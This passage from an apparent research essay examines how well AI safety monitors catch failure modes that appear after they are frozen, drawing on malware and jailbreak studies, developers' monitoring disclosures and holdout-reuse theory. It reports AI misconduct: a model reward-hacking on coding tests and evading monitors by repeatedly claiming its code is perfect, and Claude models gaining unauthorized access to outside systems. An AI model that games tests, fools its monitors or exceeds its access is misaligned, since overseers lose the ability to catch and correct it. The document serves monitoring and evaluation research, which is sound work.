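4. Write the rule for what counts as a new mode, and choose reviewers who will apply it without seeing the monitor's scores.
5. Search for failures in ways that don't depend on the monitor's alarms.
6. Score each new mode once with the saved monitor, along with safe conversations from the same months. Report the recall and false positive rate at the frozen threshold.
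7. Release the mode for training and freeze the updated monitor. Keep the old one too, so that both can face the next new mode.

The prediction in step 3 has to be one that later results could contradict. For the guard model on MOOD, the rank argument gives at most a 4 in 8 chance that recall on the next mode falls below 37.1%, the middle of its seven results, so one new mode can't refute the prediction. But if recall fell below 37.1% on each of six new modes, the developer should doubt that known and new modes are exchangeable, because if they were, this would happen only about 5% of the time (84 of the 1,716 possible orderings).

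Without the rule in step 4, a developer could make the result look better afterwards by classifying missed failures as variants of old problems and caught failures as new modes. A simple rule is to have two reviewers compare each failure with the list of known modes and count it as new only if neither can match it. Borderline cases, such as a hidden function call when the list already includes false reports, can go into a separate group of variants, with recall calculated separately.

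Step 5 matters because the estimate of recall is the share of independently found failures that the monitor flags. If every known case came from an alarm, that share would be 100% however many failures the monitor missed. Reading random unflagged conversations avoids this problem but finds very few failures. With 100 failures in a million conversations, a reviewer who reads 3,000 unflagged ones will find 0.3 failures on average, even if the monitor missed all 100.

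Reviewers can do better by reading a larger share of some groups than others. Suppose a different kind of monitor picks out 2,000 suspicious conversations, and reviewers read a random half of those and a random one in 1,000 of the rest. Each failure found in the first group counts as two, and each failure found in the second counts as 1,000. The estimated total is right on average, but one failure found in the second group can account for most of it.

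### Malware detectors tested in date order

Malware researchers can run a similar test on past data because public collections record when each app appeared. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared random splits with splits by date on Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on twice as many apps. In both studies, the detectors for the date splits trained only on apps from 2014. The table gives F1 scores for detecting malware.

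| Detector | Number of apps | Later test years | F1, random split | F1, date order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, 2018 study | 129,728 | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid, 2018 study | 129,728 | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DREBIN, extended study | 259,230 | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin, extended study | 259,230 | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features, and MaMaDroid uses the order in which an app calls Android's functions. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts at least one member of nearly every family in the training data, but a deployed detector also has to classify malware from families that didn't exist when it was trained.

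Besides putting the data in date order, Pendlebury and colleagues require the safe and malicious apps to come from the same period. If the malicious apps are older, a detector can learn to treat newer Android functions as a sign of safety. A monitor tested on failures from 2026 and safe conversations from 2025 could similarly pass by recognizing the style of a newer assistant.

Their third requirement is a realistic share of malware in the test data. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test data, F1 with the data in date order was 0.94 for DREBIN and 0.96 for MaMaDroid, so the decline almost disappeared. F1 depends on precision, which rises when most of the test cases are malicious. Recall at a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on the share of test cases that are malicious.

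To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues average the score across months, using

AUT = (1/(*N*−1)) Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2,

where *f*ₖ is the score in month *k* and *N* is the number of months. Over 24 months, the neural network had an AUT of 0.64, DREBIN 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32, even though MaMaDroid had the highest F1 in the original papers. But in the extended study, which covers four years, DREBIN did better than the neural network. Kan and colleagues also used different data and fewer features, so the longer period may not be the reason. A developer who ranks monitors by one freeze date and one test period could still get a different order with another.

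These figures average over new versions of old families and entirely new families, so they don't show how well a detector does on new families alone. The labels can also change. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped at the end of 2016 partly because antivirus programs' verdicts on an app become stable only after about a year. People's judgements about a newly found AI failure may change too, so the developer should recheck the labels before reporting a final score.

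### BELLS and what followed it

BELLS was an early statement of the same aim for language-model safeguards. Dorn and colleagues intended its emerging failure tests to estimate how well a safeguard catches problems that its developers didn't know existed. They suggested that independent third parties keep some of the tests private, and that newly found failures be added continuously while older ones move to the established tests. Dorn and Variengien (2024) placed failure modes on a timeline in *BELLS Future-Proofing Agent Supervision*, slides for a July 2024 workshop. They planned to train a safeguard on the earlier modes, test it on the later ones and measure the drop in accuracy, which they called the "generalization gap".

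The test they built in 2024 could not measure that gap because its failures had no dates and all came from the same kind of instruction. It consists of 200 records of a language-model agent playing text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, an existing benchmark. The agent was told to behave ethically in half of them and to do as many unethical things as possible in the other half. A simple detector could tell the two halves apart very well after 80 steps, and the work was useful groundwork for monitoring agents.

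Two later benchmarks from the same line of work moved towards comparing products. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested safeguards on 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. One product, LLM Guard, recognized many known jailbreaks but caught none of the plainly harmful questions in nine of the 11 categories, and 3.3% in the other two. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such products match familiar patterns instead of recognizing harm, and they call their results "just a snapshot in time".

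*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false positives, speed and cost, using a fixed list of harms and attack techniques. The list leaves out loss of control, one of the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because Waibl and colleagues consider it inapplicable to testing these systems. Many of the failures raised in the original BELLS proposal, such as agents pursuing the wrong goals, would count as loss of control. Neither benchmark tests safeguards on failures that appeared after training.

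### Jailbreaks in date order

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a frozen monitor on later examples of one failure mode, jailbreaks. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023, trained a 3-billion-parameter detector on the first month, and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its recall over the whole period was 95.8%. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, raised recall to 99.7%.

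The decline is small compared with the one for malware, probably because most of the later jailbreaks were not very new. About 3,000 of the 3,900 come from 76 templates, each combined with different harmful requests, and popular templates stayed in use for months. Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on two automated attacks that do not appear in the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. Of the attacks that produced a harmful answer, it caught 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN. A monitor can therefore score above 99% in a date-ordered test and still miss most attacks of a new kind.

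The freeze was also incomplete. The detector was built on Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, after every jailbreak in the dataset had appeared. Its pretraining data may therefore have included text about some of the later jailbreaks. Recording the cut-off for each component, as in step 2, would reveal this.

Piet and colleagues also built a way to search for jailbreaks that the detector misses. They considered starting from the detector's own output but decided against it, because that would leave out exactly those cases. Their search instead works as follows:

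1. A separate moderation tool picks out conversations in which the assistant's answer looks harmful.
2. A language model splits the user's prompt into the harmful request and the text around it.
3. The program puts ten other harmful requests into that surrounding text and sends each one to a language model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the program labels the surrounding text a jailbreak.

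This search caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. On the main dataset, 57% of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed had produced a harmful answer, and the search found three quarters of those, or about 43% of all the misses. It can't find attacks that produced no visibly harmful answer, so it would overlook a false report of success. A developer looking for an unforeseen failure needs several such searches that each miss different kinds of failure.

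### What AI developers have found in their own records

Developers' public accounts from 2026 include some information about missed failures, but none of the figures below measures a frozen monitor's recall on a later failure mode. OpenAI's disclosure in March came closest to an independent check. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the most severe level. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately.

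Employee reports don't depend on the monitor's alarms, so this is useful evidence. Its strength depends on the number of reports. Catching all of ten reported failures would support a recall above 74% at 95% confidence, and catching all of 30 would support a recall above 90%. Either figure would apply only to failures that employees notice.

A search of old records can also miss failures. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. But the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Anthropic found these in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had been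 estimating a monitor's recall, until then it would have undercounted the failures the monitor missed.

Sometimes a monitor misses a failure because it never scores the conversation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a classifier for biological risks did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Its recall on that traffic was zero, however well it would have done on a benchmark. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the logs that would have shown a problem. Anthropic later had a language model scan the stored conversations and had people check 62 that it flagged as high-risk, and they found no misuse.

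Sampling has a similar effect on a smaller scale. ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists how much internal traffic the company's offline monitors score. The share ranges from all of it, for some common agent setups, to 0.02% for traffic outside the listed categories. At 0.02%, a failure has to occur about 15,000 times before there is a 95% chance that the monitor scores even one case. The recall that matters in use is therefore

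share of failures scored × recall on those scored.

A developer should report the two factors separately, because more sampling improves the first, while improving the second requires a better monitor or a different threshold.

Companies also change their monitors after an incident, as they should. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. After such a change, the newer monitor's results can't show whether the earlier prediction was right. Saving a copy of the old monitor makes that check possible and takes little effort.

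### How a sealed test set wears out

New failure modes appear slowly, so a developer will want to test more than one monitor on each. Even if an outside organization keeps the conversations secret, the developer learns something about them from every score. Suppose a monitor scores 12% on a sealed failure mode, then 35% after the developer adds training data about tool use. The developer can infer that the failure mode probably involves tools.

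*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how reusing a hold-out set can mislead even a careful analyst. Its experiment used 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. An imaginary analyst put half of the examples in a hold-out set, kept features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the hold-out set, which was no longer an independent test because the analyst had already used it to choose the features.

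The number of possible answers limits how much reusing the test set can raise the chance of a misleading score. A series of *k* yes-or-no answers has at most 2ᵏ possible outcomes, and each could lead the developer to a different next monitor. Suppose any monitor chosen in advance has a 1% chance of getting a badly misleading score. After *k* answers, the chance for the next monitor is at most 2ᵏ × 1%. This limit is 32% after five answers and exceeds 100% after seven, when it is no longer informative. Percentages reveal more than yes-or-no answers, so they use up the test set faster.

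A query limit works better if it also caps the number of surprising answers. Suppose the organization holding the test says only whether a monitor met its predicted recall, and stops answering after the first failure. Before the 20th query, there are 20 possible sequences of answers instead of 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, so a 0.1% chance of a misleading result rises to at most 2%. Dwork and colleagues call this method SparseValidate.

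Their other method, Thresholdout, adds noise. The analyst has full access to the training set but can reach the hold-out set only through a program:

1. For each query, the program compares the average result on the training set with that on the hold-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the hold-out set.
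3. If they differ by more, it returns the hold-out result with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, this prevented the false 63% in the experiment, but the reported accuracy could be off by up to about 4 points. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the hold-out set, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

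This method doesn't suit monitors well. The guard model did far worse on held-out failures than on familiar ones, so almost every query would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the comparison can use any advance estimate in place of the training result, so a developer could use the recall predicted from known held-out failure modes.

Sample size is the harder problem, because the guarantee assumes independent examples, and for a claim about new failure modes each mode counts as one example. One condition in the proof requires at least ln(6/β)/τ² examples, where τ is the tolerated error and β is the chance of exceeding it. Tolerating an error of 10 percentage points with a 5% chance of exceeding it would therefore require at least 479 modes. A sealed set with thousands of conversations from one mode could meet the condition for conversations of that mode, but the noise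 would not stop the developer from learning what kind of failure the set contains.

For monitors, replacing used failure modes is more practical than protecting them with noise. The outside organization can allow one query per release and publish a log of all queries. Once a mode's results have influenced a monitor, it joins the training data and a newly found mode takes its place. If three new modes turn up each year, there are enough for a few tests on unused modes each year, but not for a test of every weekly version. The Good–Turing estimate can help predict how many replacements will turn up.

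### Training against one monitor can weaken another

A monitor can also lose accuracy when the model it monitors changes, even if the monitor's weights and test set stay the same. Developers may want to train a model against one monitor, by penalizing outputs that it scores as suspicious, and keep a second monitor out of training to check the result. In July 2026, researchers tested whether the second monitor still works after this training.

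They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on programming problems where it could earn the reward by writing code that merely produced the expected answer to a visible test. The training also penalized the model according to the suspicion score of one of six monitors. Four of these used a weak or a strong language model, which read either the output alone or the output with the model's reasoning. The other two were probes, one for deception and one for this kind of cheating, which read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Any loss of accuracy therefore came from changes in that text, not in the trained model's internal representations.

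The researchers distinguished two ways for a monitor to get worse. In evasion, cheating receives lower scores than before, so it may slip under an old threshold. In degradation, the monitor becomes less able to separate cheating from honest code. They measured the second with

*d*′ = (average score for cheating − average score for honest code) / standard deviation.

If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, AUROC equals Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A *d*′ of zero therefore gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

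| Monitor used in training | Effect on the monitors left out |
|---|---|
| A probe | All the language-model monitors degraded strongly |
| A weak language model | The probes seemed to degrade |
| A strong language model | Most other monitors seemed to get better at separating the two |
| None | Most monitors degraded slightly |

The last row shows that some loss occurs even without pressure from a monitor, because the model's behaviour changes as it learns to cheat. On average, the model never learned to fool the strong language model by much.

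In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weak language-model monitor that read both reasoning and output. The trained model began to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This fooled the weak monitors, and both probes lost all ability to tell cheating from honest code. The strong monitor that read the reasoning also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.996 to 0.810, because it now rated honest code as more suspicious. The model had started praising its honest code in the same way.

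The experiments used one model and one kind of task over a few dozen runs. Many of the error bars are wide, and the size of any particular effect could easily change in a larger study. The experiments still establish that leaving a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate, and that the effect can carry over from probes to language models, even though the two take quite different inputs.

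A monitor is therefore "held out" only relative to a particular model and its training history. Developers who use the term should say which monitors the model was trained against, and retest the held-out monitor on examples of cheating from the new model. They may also need to reset its threshold, because the researchers found evasion more often than degradation.

Not penalizing a model directly for triggering a monitor removes the most obvious pressure to evade it. Anthropic has deployed a classifier in its training environments that it modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Some pressure can remain if developers repeatedly stop or redesign training runs when a monitor raises alarms, because they then keep the models that trigger fewer alarms. Checking a held-out monitor several times during a run helps developers notice a decline early, but each check that leads them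 to change the training is also another query to the test.
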